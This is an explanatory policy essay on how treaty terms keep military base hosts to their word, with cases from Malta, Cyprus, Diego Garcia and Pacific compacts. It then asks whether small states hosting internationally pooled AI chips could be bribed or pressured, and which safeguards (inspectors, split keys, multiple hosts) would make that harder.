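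A complete contract would settle in advance what each side must do in every situation. Spruyt, summarizing the theory in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, explains why long agreements fall short of this. The parties cannot foresee every event, bargaining over remote possibilities takes time and effort, and an outsider such as a court must be able to check whether each side has complied. The parties therefore sign an incomplete contract, which leaves some terms for later.

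Whoever holds the residual rights of control decides any use that the contract does not mention. Suppose an agreement lets a tenant refuel aircraft, and ten years later the tenant wants to fly armed drones from the same runway. If the host holds the residual rights, the tenant has to ask permission and probably pay for it, but a tenant that holds them can go ahead without asking.

In most base agreements the host, as the sovereign, holds the residual rights. Cooley and Spruyt expect such agreements to be renegotiated, since both sides learn what the first text left out and want to settle it. Spruyt predicts that the holder of the residual rights will then bargain hard for a larger share of the gains, and that holding these rights may matter more than military strength.

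Leverage therefore moves towards the host over time. Once the tenant has built on the site, the host can demand better terms because the tenant would lose its investment by leaving. The tenant must also go back to the host whenever it needs something new. Leverage shifts faster when the host has other possible partners. Spruyt's example is Uzbekistan in 2005, when Russia signalled that it would interfere less in Uzbek affairs than the United States did.

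Since a tenant that fears hold-up builds less, the host also gains if it can show that it will keep its word.

### A test for treaty terms

A treaty term holds a host to its word if breaking the agreement would cost the host more than a rival can offer. The hypothetical base described earlier brings the host $55 million a year in rent and costs it $10 million a year, so breaking the agreement would cost the host $45 million a year. A trusted rival that offers $50 million therefore gives the host a reason to break the agreement or demand more. If the host would also lose trade benefits worth $15 million a year, the rival would have to offer more than $60 million.

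A term can also work by taking the decision out of the host's hands.

### Long leases and notice periods

A long lease removes the regular renewal talks in which a host would otherwise ask for more. But it adds little to what a host loses by breaking the lease, because the host gives up the same rent in any given year whether the lease had one year left or fifty.

A fixed term can give a foreign military little protection, as Britain found in Malta. When Malta became independent from Britain in 1964, it let British forces stay for ten years in return for about £5 million a year in aid. Dom Mintoff became prime minister in June 1971, declared the agreement invalid and demanded far more. Britain offered £9.5 million a year. When Mintoff set a deadline for a further payment, Britain began to withdraw its forces.

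Britain and Malta settled in March 1972 on £14 million a year until March 1979. Britain's share was £5.25 million, hardly more than before. Its NATO allies paid the rest, mainly because they feared the Soviet navy would move in. Malta agreed to keep Soviet-bloc forces out.

The 1964 agreement did not hold Malta to its word because Malta risked only a small payment and the jobs at the bases, while Libya was offering money and NATO had reason to pay to keep its rivals out. The 1972 agreement lasted its full term, then Mintoff let it expire and the British left. The higher rent probably helped, but so did the short term, since Malta could leave lawfully after only seven years.

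A notice period gives the tenant time to move or make a better offer. Kyrgyzstan's six months' notice in 2009 was long enough for the United States to negotiate a new agreement, but Uzbekistan's 180 days only gave the Americans time to withdraw. A notice period does not penalize a host for ending the agreement, and a government can ignore it. Niger cancelled its agreement with immediate effect in 2024, although the withdrawal still took about six months.

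### Instalments and money held by others

A host paid in instalments risks losing the remaining payments if it breaks its word. Russia gave up this protection in 2009 by paying Kyrgyzstan in advance.

Paying in instalments protects the tenant less as an agreement nears its end. Under a 20-year deal worth $50 million a year, a host that breaks it after five years gives up $750 million, but after 18 years it gives up only $100 million. A rival that can offer the host a single large payment should therefore wait until late in the deal. Instalments also leave the host exposed to a tenant that stops paying.

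The Compacts of Free Association show both the strength and the weakness of paying this way. Under these treaties, the United States funds and defends Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia, and can keep other countries' forces out. In March 2024, Congress approved a renewal that provides $7.1 billion over 20 years. Palau's share is $889 million, or about $44 million a year for a country of roughly 18,000 people.

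Congress took so long to vote on new funding that the previous funding for the Marshall Islands and Micronesia ran out in September 2023. It had still not voted in February 2024, when Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, told an American senator that China had offered to fill every hotel room in the country and to pay $20 million a year for two acres of land for a "call center". The rent was less than half of the American funding, but the tourists could have been worth more than either.

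A third party can reduce this distrust by holding the money and releasing it as the host complies. The best-known example is the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion in Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, and Iran got access once the 52 hostages had left the country. Everyone could see whether the hostages had left, but a base agreement would need someone to judge, for decades, whether a month's delay or a flight restriction counted as a breach.

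The compacts came closer to this in 2004, when the United States began paying into investment funds for the Marshall Islands and Micronesia. But Americans held most of the seats on the committees that ran the funds, so the islanders were relying on the United States rather than a neutral party.

### Ratification and arbitration

A vote in parliament to approve an agreement makes it harder for a later government to dismiss it as a ruler's private deal. The vote also makes breaking the agreement more politically damaging, but mainly for parties that voted in favour. It does little to restrain soldiers who have closed the parliament in a coup.

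Ratified agreements may also last because they had more support to begin with, whether or not the vote itself binds the host. Parliaments reject some unpopular agreements, as those of Turkey and the Philippines did.

Arbitration lets an independent tribunal decide who is in breach. An award against the host can cost it money and warn other investors, but only if the host pays or has assets abroad that courts can seize. Djibouti kept the Doraleh terminal despite the awards against it.

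### Retained sovereignty and security guarantees

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain avoided the risk of a host breaking its word by keeping sovereignty over Akrotiri and Dhekelia, two areas that cover about 3 percent of the island. Britain promised to use them only for military purposes. Because Britain does not rent the land, no Cypriot government can end a lease or raise the rent there.

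This even reversed the usual bargaining position over money. Britain gave Cyprus aid for the first few years, then stopped in the mid-1960s after fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Cyprus says Britain still owes it money, but Cyprus has no base agreement to withhold. The bases, however, still rely on the surrounding republic for workers, roads and utilities.

Retained sovereignty also depends on other states accepting it. Britain used the same method in the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. It separated the islands from its colony Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and evicted up to 2,000 people so that the United States could build a base on Diego Garcia. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed Mauritius's decolonisation. The UN General Assembly then voted 116 to 6 for Britain to leave within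 six months.

Britain stayed, but it began negotiating over sovereignty in 2022. Its legal position in Cyprus is stronger, because Cyprus signed the 1960 treaty that created the base areas.

If a security guarantee is part of the deal, a host that evicts its tenant loses protection as well as money. The compacts oblige the United States to defend the islands as it would its own territory, and they let islanders live and work in the United States without visas. China could match the cash more easily than the defense commitment or the visa-free access.

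A security guarantee is worth little to a host that sees no threat or doubts that the tenant would fight to defend it. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence of Cyprus in 1960. When Turkey invaded in 1974, Britain did not intervene, but it kept its bases because its right to them did not depend on the guarantee.

### The Diego Garcia treaty

Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025 that would replace British sovereignty over the Chagos with strict treaty terms. The *Agreement concerning the Chagos Archipelago including Diego Garcia* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2025) recognises Mauritius as sovereign but lets Britain exercise Mauritius's rights on Diego Garcia for 99 years and run the base there with the United States.

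On paper, Mauritius keeps every right that it does not hand over. But it can use most of these, including its control of fishing and of commercial activity unrelated to the base on Diego Garcia, only with the agreement of a joint commission in which Britain has a veto. Britain does not need permission for military operations from the base. It only has to inform Mauritius "expeditiously" of an armed attack launched from there on another state.

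Mauritius could end the treaty only if Britain failed to pay, if Britain attacked or threatened to attack Mauritius, or if an attack on Mauritius came from the base. Britain could then take the matter to a five-member tribunal in The Hague. For all other disputes, the treaty allows only negotiation. Britain had reason to prefer negotiation after losing to Mauritius in international legal proceedings.

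Other terms guard against rivals. Foreign security forces would need both governments' consent to be on the outer islands, except in some emergencies. Australia's exclusion clauses restrict third parties in the Pacific in a similar way. If the treaty expired after 99 years without an extension, Mauritius would have to offer Britain the same terms as any other bidder for another 40 years. A rival could raise the price, but Britain could keep the site by matching it.

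Britain would pay Mauritius £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million a year for the next ten. When the payment fell, a separate development grant of £45 million a year would start, keeping the total at £165 million a year. Mauritius would also set up a trust fund for the Chagossians, the islanders and their descendants, and Britain would put £40 million into it.

The British government estimates the cost at £101 million a year on average in 2025/26 prices, with a present value of about £3.4 billion (Nishimura & Asahi, 2025). The Conservative opposition puts it at £35 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from inflation and from how heavily each side discounts payments due many decades from now.

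### Who stopped the Diego Garcia treaty

At the start of December 2026 the treaty was still not in force, though Mauritius had not broken its word. The obstacle was the United States, which is not a party but runs most of the base.

For the treaty to take effect, Britain and Mauritius need only notify each other that they have finished their own procedures. But Britain had promised not to ratify it without American support, and also needed to update a 1966 agreement with the United States about the use of the islands. Officials had finished the text of the updated agreement by April 2026, but President Donald Trump had turned against the treaty and Britain and the United States could not sign, according to a minister's statement in Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026).

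Trump's government had welcomed the treaty in 2025. In January 2026, during the dispute over Greenland, Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY", according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). Britain then initially refused to let American forces use Diego Garcia to attack Iran. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) describes both disputes as the background to the withdrawal of American support.

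The British Parliament caused a smaller delay. The House of Lords amended the bill needed to implement the treaty and sent it back to the Commons in January. The bill was too far along to carry over into the next session, so it lapsed when the session ended that spring. The government could introduce a new bill, but that would not remove Trump's objection. In September, after Trump again called the deal "terrible", a minister confirmed that Britain would rework it, according to CNA's *UK says will revisit Chagos deal after latest Trump criticism* (2026).

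The British and Mauritian prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, later agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Ramgoolam told his parliament on 17 November that Mauritius was considering all options under international law. He also insisted that Britain and the United States could not settle the islands' future without Mauritius. Neither Britain nor the United States had responded officially by 23 November, according to Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*.

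Mauritius has little to bargain with. The base keeps operating during the delay, while Mauritius gets none of the £165 million a year it had hoped to use to reduce its debt. Mauritius had also promised for years to let the base stay, so it cannot easily threaten to close it. The Institute for Security Studies sees a possible advantage for Mauritius in 2036, when the British-American arrangements expire, but Britain and the United States extended them without Mauritius in 2016.

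Ramgoolam has also invoked Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on treaties, according to allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026). The article forbids a state that has signed a treaty from defeating the treaty's purpose before ratification, but does not oblige the state to ratify. It would help Mauritius most if Britain tried to dispose of the islands some other way. In June, Carter's *Trump eyeing purchase of Chagos Islands to secure Diego Garcia* (2026) relayed a report that Trump was exploring a purchase.

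### How the terms compare

The table applies the test to each term by itself.

| Term | Does it make breach more costly for the host? | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long lease | Very little | The host can afford to lose the rent |
| Notice period | No, it only delays the loss of the site | The host ignores it or nobody makes a better offer |
| Instalments | Yes, by the unpaid amount | Few payments remain, or the tenant may not pay |
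| Money held by a third party | Yes, by the amount held | Nobody can agree on what counts as a breach |
| Ratification | Somewhat, through domestic politics | The new rulers took no part in the vote |
| Arbitration | Only if the award is enforceable | The host refuses to pay |
| Retained sovereignty | The host has no agreement to break | Other states reject the tenant's title |
| Security guarantee | Yes, if the host fears an attack | The host feels safe or distrusts the tenant |

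Instalments and a believable guarantee do the most to keep a host to its word, because the host would soon feel their loss if it broke the agreement. A long lease helps mainly when combined with them. If the Diego Garcia treaty came into force, Mauritius would forfeit £165 million (about $219 million) a year by breaking it, more than three times the American rent in Djibouti. A rival would also have to trust Mauritius to remove a base with about 2,500 mostly American personnel, which Mauritius could not do by force.

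### Whether binding terms look colonial

Terms that leave a host no way out can give people a reason to oppose a base. Cooley and Nexon argue that the partly imperial character of American basing leaves the United States vulnerable to bargaining failures. Mauritius won wide support in its campaign for the Chagos by presenting the dispute as unfinished decolonisation.

The campaign did not close the base. Diego Garcia supported American operations from the Vietnam War to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan while Britain's claim to the islands weakened. The colonial objection has so far caused Britain legal and diplomatic trouble, but the United States has kept its access.

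Defenders of binding terms can also cite agreements that hosts approved and that pay well. The compacts with the Marshall Islands and Micronesia have been in force since 1986, and both countries have renewed them twice. Ramgoolam similarly argues that Mauritian consent to the Diego Garcia treaty would give the base the legal certainty it has always lacked, and British ministers agree.

The compacts are weak evidence of how other hosts would behave, though, because these countries are very small and no rival power could easily match the right to live in the United States that their citizens have. Generous payments did not keep the US air base at Manas, Kyrgyzstan, open after its lease ran out.

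Mauritius's consent may also weaken over the agreement's 99 years. After the thirteenth year, Britain's annual payment would rise only with British inflation. If the Mauritian economy then grew by 3 percent a year in real terms, after 50 more years the payment would be less than a quarter as large relative to the economy. Mauritius would still face the same restrictions but would have much less to lose by breaking them.

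## Whether a small host of pooled AI chips could be bought or pressured

Most proposals for pooled compute would leave the chips in the countries that own them, but at least one would put them in third countries. A small country could then host chips worth more than its whole economy, and a buyer could use them from anywhere.

### Who has proposed pooling chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Each member would have 120 days to move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely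 used Nvidia chip, into facilities declared to an international technical body and open to inspectors. Before moving any chips, a member would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval.

The article on gathering chips keeps them within each member's own jurisdiction and does not provide for sites in third states. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the focus is on hardware because software is hard to monitor, while only a few companies design and make AI chips.

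Other proposals would pool chips for different reasons. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) suggests that European and other "bridge powers" could combine their computing capacity to build their own leading AI models. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would hold most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities. The organisation's decision-making would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union.

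Research on verification comes closer to requiring a neutral site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways for countries to check each other's claims about AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that rival states would verify together and that could process sensitive information without exposing it. A third state would be an obvious place to build such a data centre.

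The clearest plan for third-state sites is Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chinese data centres go to Canada and American ones to Mongolia, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* explains that the aim is to stop a country that breaks the deal from seizing a decisive advantage in computing. If the deal collapsed, the other side could disable or destroy the chips first.

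Each power's chips would sit near its opponent, much like hostages. Each power would also keep its troops away from the country hosting its chips, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

Few of these proposals discuss whether the host would stay loyal. Friedman criticises Plan A for treating the hosts as locations rather than sovereign actors. The omission matters because each host depends heavily on the opponent of the power whose chips it would hold. Mongolia sells roughly nine-tenths of its exports to China, and Canada sells most of its exports to the United States. This dependence suits a plan in which the opponent must be able to destroy the chips, but it could also help the opponent take and use them.

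Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) pays more attention to hosts, though it covers American infrastructure rather than chips pooled by treaty. It warns that host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. It also notes that a government may already have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change their operations. A host with that power could interfere with a site by issuing an ordinary legal order, without seizing anything.

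### How a chip site differs from a base

A military base is useful only in its location, but AI chips can serve users in other countries, and thieves can carry many of them away. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while some others, such as Cerebras's much larger WSE-3, are far harder to steal.

Misused chips can also cause damage quickly. The MIRI draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations in total. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach this limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach it in about three hours, and in 90 days they could do roughly 770 times as much. A real project would also need time to prepare its data and software. Recovering the chips afterwards would not undo the training, because a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy.

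A tenant that loses a base can bid for it again, as the United States did at Manas within about four months. If a host handed over a chip site for four months, the buyer might get what it wanted from the chips in that time.

Seized chips are harder to keep useful than a seized base or port. They lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, and they need a large electricity supply, spare parts and specialists. Djibouti could seize a container terminal and earn money from it for years, but a small state that seized a chip site would probably struggle to run it alone. The main danger is therefore a foreign buyer who can supply what the host lacks. Spare parts and ageing matter much less to a buyer who needs the chips for only a few months.

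Bargaining over fees would differ too. Many countries could house a data centre, so a tenant can usually start with good alternatives, which means a low price in the rent formula. Fewer countries would be suitable for pooled chips because the host would have to be acceptable to rival powers.

After construction, the host could ask for more. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that even a doubling of electricity prices would cost an American data centre less than a one-year delay. An owner that would lose a year by moving should therefore accept a large increase in charges. But computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost, and the owner can take it elsewhere if the host allows its removal. This portability gives the owner some protection against such demands, though it also makes the chips easier to steal.

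### Past offers and the value of a large site

The offers in the three main base cases were large for their hosts. The table compares them with each country's approximate annual GDP.

| Offer | Amount ($ million) | Host's GDP ($ billion) | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan 2009, whole Russian package | 2,300 | 4.7 | 49% |
| Kyrgyzstan 2009, grant and loan that Russia paid | 450 | 4.7 | 10% |
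| Djibouti 2020, one year's rent from all five tenants | 129 | 3.2 | 4% |
| Solomon Islands 2026, Australian funding over ten years | 490 | 1.8 | 27% |
| Solomon Islands 2026, average for one year | 49 | 1.8 | 3% |

A large chip site is worth much more than any of these offers. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 100,000 would have cost $3.1 billion, about the same as Djibouti's GDP in 2020. Newer sites cost more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Nvidia's equipment alone would cost about 19 times the annual GDP of Solomon Islands.

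A buyer could therefore offer a small host two years' GDP and pay only a tenth of the equipment's cost. None of the bases in the earlier cases gave rivals a reason to offer that much.

Most buyers would not need to bribe anyone, because they could buy chips on the open market. The Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026. A disloyal host's likely customers are states that cannot buy enough chips legally, or that want to use them in ways a treaty forbids. The MIRI draft would deny larger clusters to countries outside the agreement. An excluded state would pay more for access to a pooled site if such controls worked well.

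### A worked example of the turning price

A host that cares only about money turns against the chips' owners if an offer exceeds the fees it would lose plus the penalties it expects. A buyer will pay no more than the value of the chips to it, multiplied by its chance of getting to use them. A sale is therefore possible when

chance of use × value to the buyer > lost fees + expected penalties

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a host earns $100 million a year from a site, about one and a half times the American rent in Djibouti, and the agreement has five years left. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the lost fees are worth about $379 million today. If the host also expects penalties worth $1 billion, its turning price is about $1.38 billion.

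A buyer that values the chips at $20 billion and has a 50 percent chance of using them would pay up to $10 billion. If the two sides settle halfway between that and the least the host would accept, the host gets about $5.7 billion, more than three times the annual GDP of Solomon Islands.

With a 5 percent chance of using the chips, the buyer can pay only $1 billion, and the purchase fails. Making payment conditional on success would not help, because the host would then have only a 5 percent chance of being paid and would ask for about $28 billion, more than the chips are worth to the buyer.

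In this example, the sale becomes impossible once the chance of use falls below about 7 percent. The owners can make the site safer by changing the terms to raise that break-even point.

| Terms | Turning price ($ billion) | Value to the buyer ($ billion) | Break-even chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.38 | 20 | 7% |
| Fees tripled to $300 million a year | 2.14 | 20 | 11% |
| Expected penalties tripled to $3 billion | 3.38 | 20 | 17% |
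| Chips and fees split equally among four hosts, each facing the full penalty | 1.09 | 5 | 22% |

Raising fees is the least effective measure. Using fees alone, the owners would have to pay almost $2.4 billion a year, more than Solomon Islands' GDP, to outbid a buyer with a 50 percent chance of success.

The owners' position improves as the chips age. Suppose the chips lose 30 percent of their value to the buyer each year. After four years they are worth $4.8 billion, the host has one year of fees left, and the break-even chance has risen to 23 percent. A base host becomes easier to buy off as its remaining payments run down, but a chip site may become safer because the chips lose value faster. The advantage lasts only until the owners install new chips.

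The $1 billion in penalties is an expected cost, so it already allows for the chance that nobody will enforce them. A $5 billion fine with a one-in-five chance of being collected counts as $1 billion. The arbitration awards that Djibouti has not paid suggest that fines should be discounted heavily when collecting them depends on the host's cooperation.

As with bases, a buyer could also make its offer to the ruler instead of the country. A ruler who receives none of the fees, and expects to be abroad before any penalty takes effect, might accept much less than $1.38 billion.

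A host may also refuse to sell because it fears what the buyer would do. MIRI argues that superintelligent AI anywhere would threaten the national security of every state. A government that believed this would weigh the danger to itself against the buyer's offer, just as a base host that fears the tenant's enemy is harder to buy off. A host chosen only because it is cheap and neutral may not share this fear.

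Pressure can replace some or all of the payment. If a powerful neighbour could do $1.38 billion of harm to the host, and the host expected to avoid it by complying, the neighbour would not have to pay anything. That sum is less than a year's GDP for Solomon Islands, and a large trading partner could do that much harm by closing a border. The neighbour might not want the chips for itself. It could ask the host only to keep inspectors out for a few weeks, which the host may see as a much smaller step than selling the site.

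### Existing hosts in the Gulf and Luxembourg

The closest existing cases are American chips in the Gulf. The United States has tried to control them mainly through export licences. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* analyses a rule, since withdrawn, that would have governed which countries could import advanced chips and how many, where importers could put them, and how they had to secure them. President Donald Trump's administration then negotiated country by country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both meet security and reporting requirements.

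According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), the Emirates spent years persuading Washington to sell them the best chips and eventually got the same access as European countries. In May 2025 they announced a complex that would draw five gigawatts and, by Huang's estimate, cost at least $250 billion.

This gives the supplier leverage over the host that a base tenant rarely has. The Emirates want the chips for their own industry and will need further deliveries because chips age quickly. Washington can respond to a breach by refusing the next licence, without going to court or collecting a fine. The threat is weaker if another supplier can offer good enough chips.

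A small country that only rented out land would lose little if the next delivery of chips went elsewhere. The owners could give it more to lose by providing computing time in place of some of the rent. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reward for joining their proposed agreement. If a host's hospitals, banks and ministries relied on such access, the host would have more to lose by breaking its commitments. A buyer short of chips would also find computing time harder to match than cash.

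The Emirates' record is still weak evidence about small hosts. The Emirati economy is more than 100 times the size of Djibouti's, so a billion dollars would hardly tempt the Emirates. They also rely on the United States for defence.

Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of its most important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, an arrangement known as a data embassy. Luxembourg agreed not to search or seize the premises, and its officials need Estonia's permission to enter. These protections resemble an embassy's, although the site has no diplomats.

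A similar clause would help with the legal powers that Brookings worries about, because the host would give up its right to issue orders to the site. For pooled chips, the clause would also have to guarantee entry to inspectors from several countries. Estonia's experience is a weak test of whether a host would keep such a promise under pressure. Luxembourg is rich and, like Estonia, belongs to the European Union and NATO. Estonia keeps its original databases at home and stores copies in Luxembourg, so Luxembourg could not cripple the Estonian state by closing the site. The databases would also be worth far less to most buyers than a large stock of AI chips.

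### Data centres struck in the war with Iran

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that two in the Emirates took direct hits and that a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. The attacks weakened buildings and interrupted power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

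AWS divides each region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Markovic reports that most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

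The attacks also hurt the Gulf's business as a host. OpenAI was supposed to be the five-gigawatt complex's first tenant and take a fifth of its capacity, but it had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to Hindustan Times. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates were considering underground data centres. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that an 18-month delay caused by the war would drop the Emirates to fourth in its ranking of countries in which to build.

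Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. So a data centre can make its host a target, as a base can. A facility holding both American and Chinese chips might be safer from those two powers, since each would destroy its own property by attacking it, but that would not deter a country outside the agreement.

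Plan A relies on this vulnerability, because each side must be able to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses. The host would be agreeing in advance to a possible attack on its territory. It would presumably want air defences, a site far from its cities, or payment for the risk. Strong air defences would undermine the plan. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the equipment.

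### What could make a purchase fail

In the worked example, the owners gain most by reducing the buyer's chance of using the chips. A remote shutdown that worked nine times out of ten would cut that chance from 50 percent to 5 percent, enough to stop the sale.

Dependable controls built into chips do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that controls able to resist capable states would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. They think engineers could add such controls to existing chips in one to two years if the authorities already knew where the chips were. Until then, they would use inspectors with continuing physical access. Forethought also doubts that built-in shutdown controls would work when needed.

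Simpler controls would do less. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, supports a bill that would require exported chips to confirm roughly where they are. It stresses that this check could not slow a chip or switch it off. The check might show that a chip had left the host country, but it would not reveal how a chip still in the building was being used.

Someone could use a reliable shutdown for the wrong reason. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might gain by having both sides' chips destroyed. It adds that radar can give clear warning of a nuclear attack, while experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes before one side acts. A Plan A author replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than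 the current situation, and invited critics to suggest a better one.

Another safeguard is to split control of the cryptographic keys that authorise work on the chips. If the site ran a job only when several countries had approved it, a buyer could not get what it wanted by paying the host alone. But every country holding part of the key could stop the whole site, and might demand concessions for its approval. Split keys also depend on hardware that enforces the rule reliably. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes verification hardware that someone would still have to build and install. Even with split keys, the host could still cut off the electricity.

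Joint staffing would put specialists from each owner in the building, where they would notice unusual work sooner than visiting inspectors could. The MIRI draft suggests siting clusters where inspectors can reach them from an international airport within 12 hours, but a site with 100,000 H100s could in principle pass the training limit in three hours. The host could still send police to remove the staff or refuse them visas, but expelling them would immediately warn the owners. Individual employees could also be easier to bribe or threaten than a government, so the owners would have to watch their own people as well as the host.

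Spreading the chips among several hosts makes each host less valuable to a buyer. In the example, using four hosts raises the break-even chance from 7 percent to 22 percent, even though each earns a quarter of the fees. The increase would be larger if the buyer needed most of the chips together.

But more hosts also mean more elections, coups and creditors to worry about. If each of four hosts had a 10 percent chance of breaking the agreement, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would break it would be about one in three. The sites would also have to be in different countries, because the war affected several of AWS's zones in Bahrain. The MIRI draft also limits this approach by asking members to use no more sites than inspectors can cover.

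Guarantors are outside powers that promise to protect the host from threats and to punish it if it breaks its word. They could raise the expected penalty for betrayal well above anything in the treaty's own funds. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter countries outside its agreement. The same coalition could cut off a host that broke its word. How much this would hurt depends on how heavily the host's economy relied on AI services by then, and on whether the buyer could replace them.

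Guarantors are less effective if one of them is the buyer. In the MIRI draft, the ruling council starts with only the United States and China as members, and it can take new action only if all members agree. If one of them had bought or threatened the host, it could block a joint response. The other could still impose sanctions or take stronger measures alone, but the host would have a great power on its side. A group of smaller countries might judge a breach more fairly, but it would have less power to punish the host or to protect it from the United States or China.
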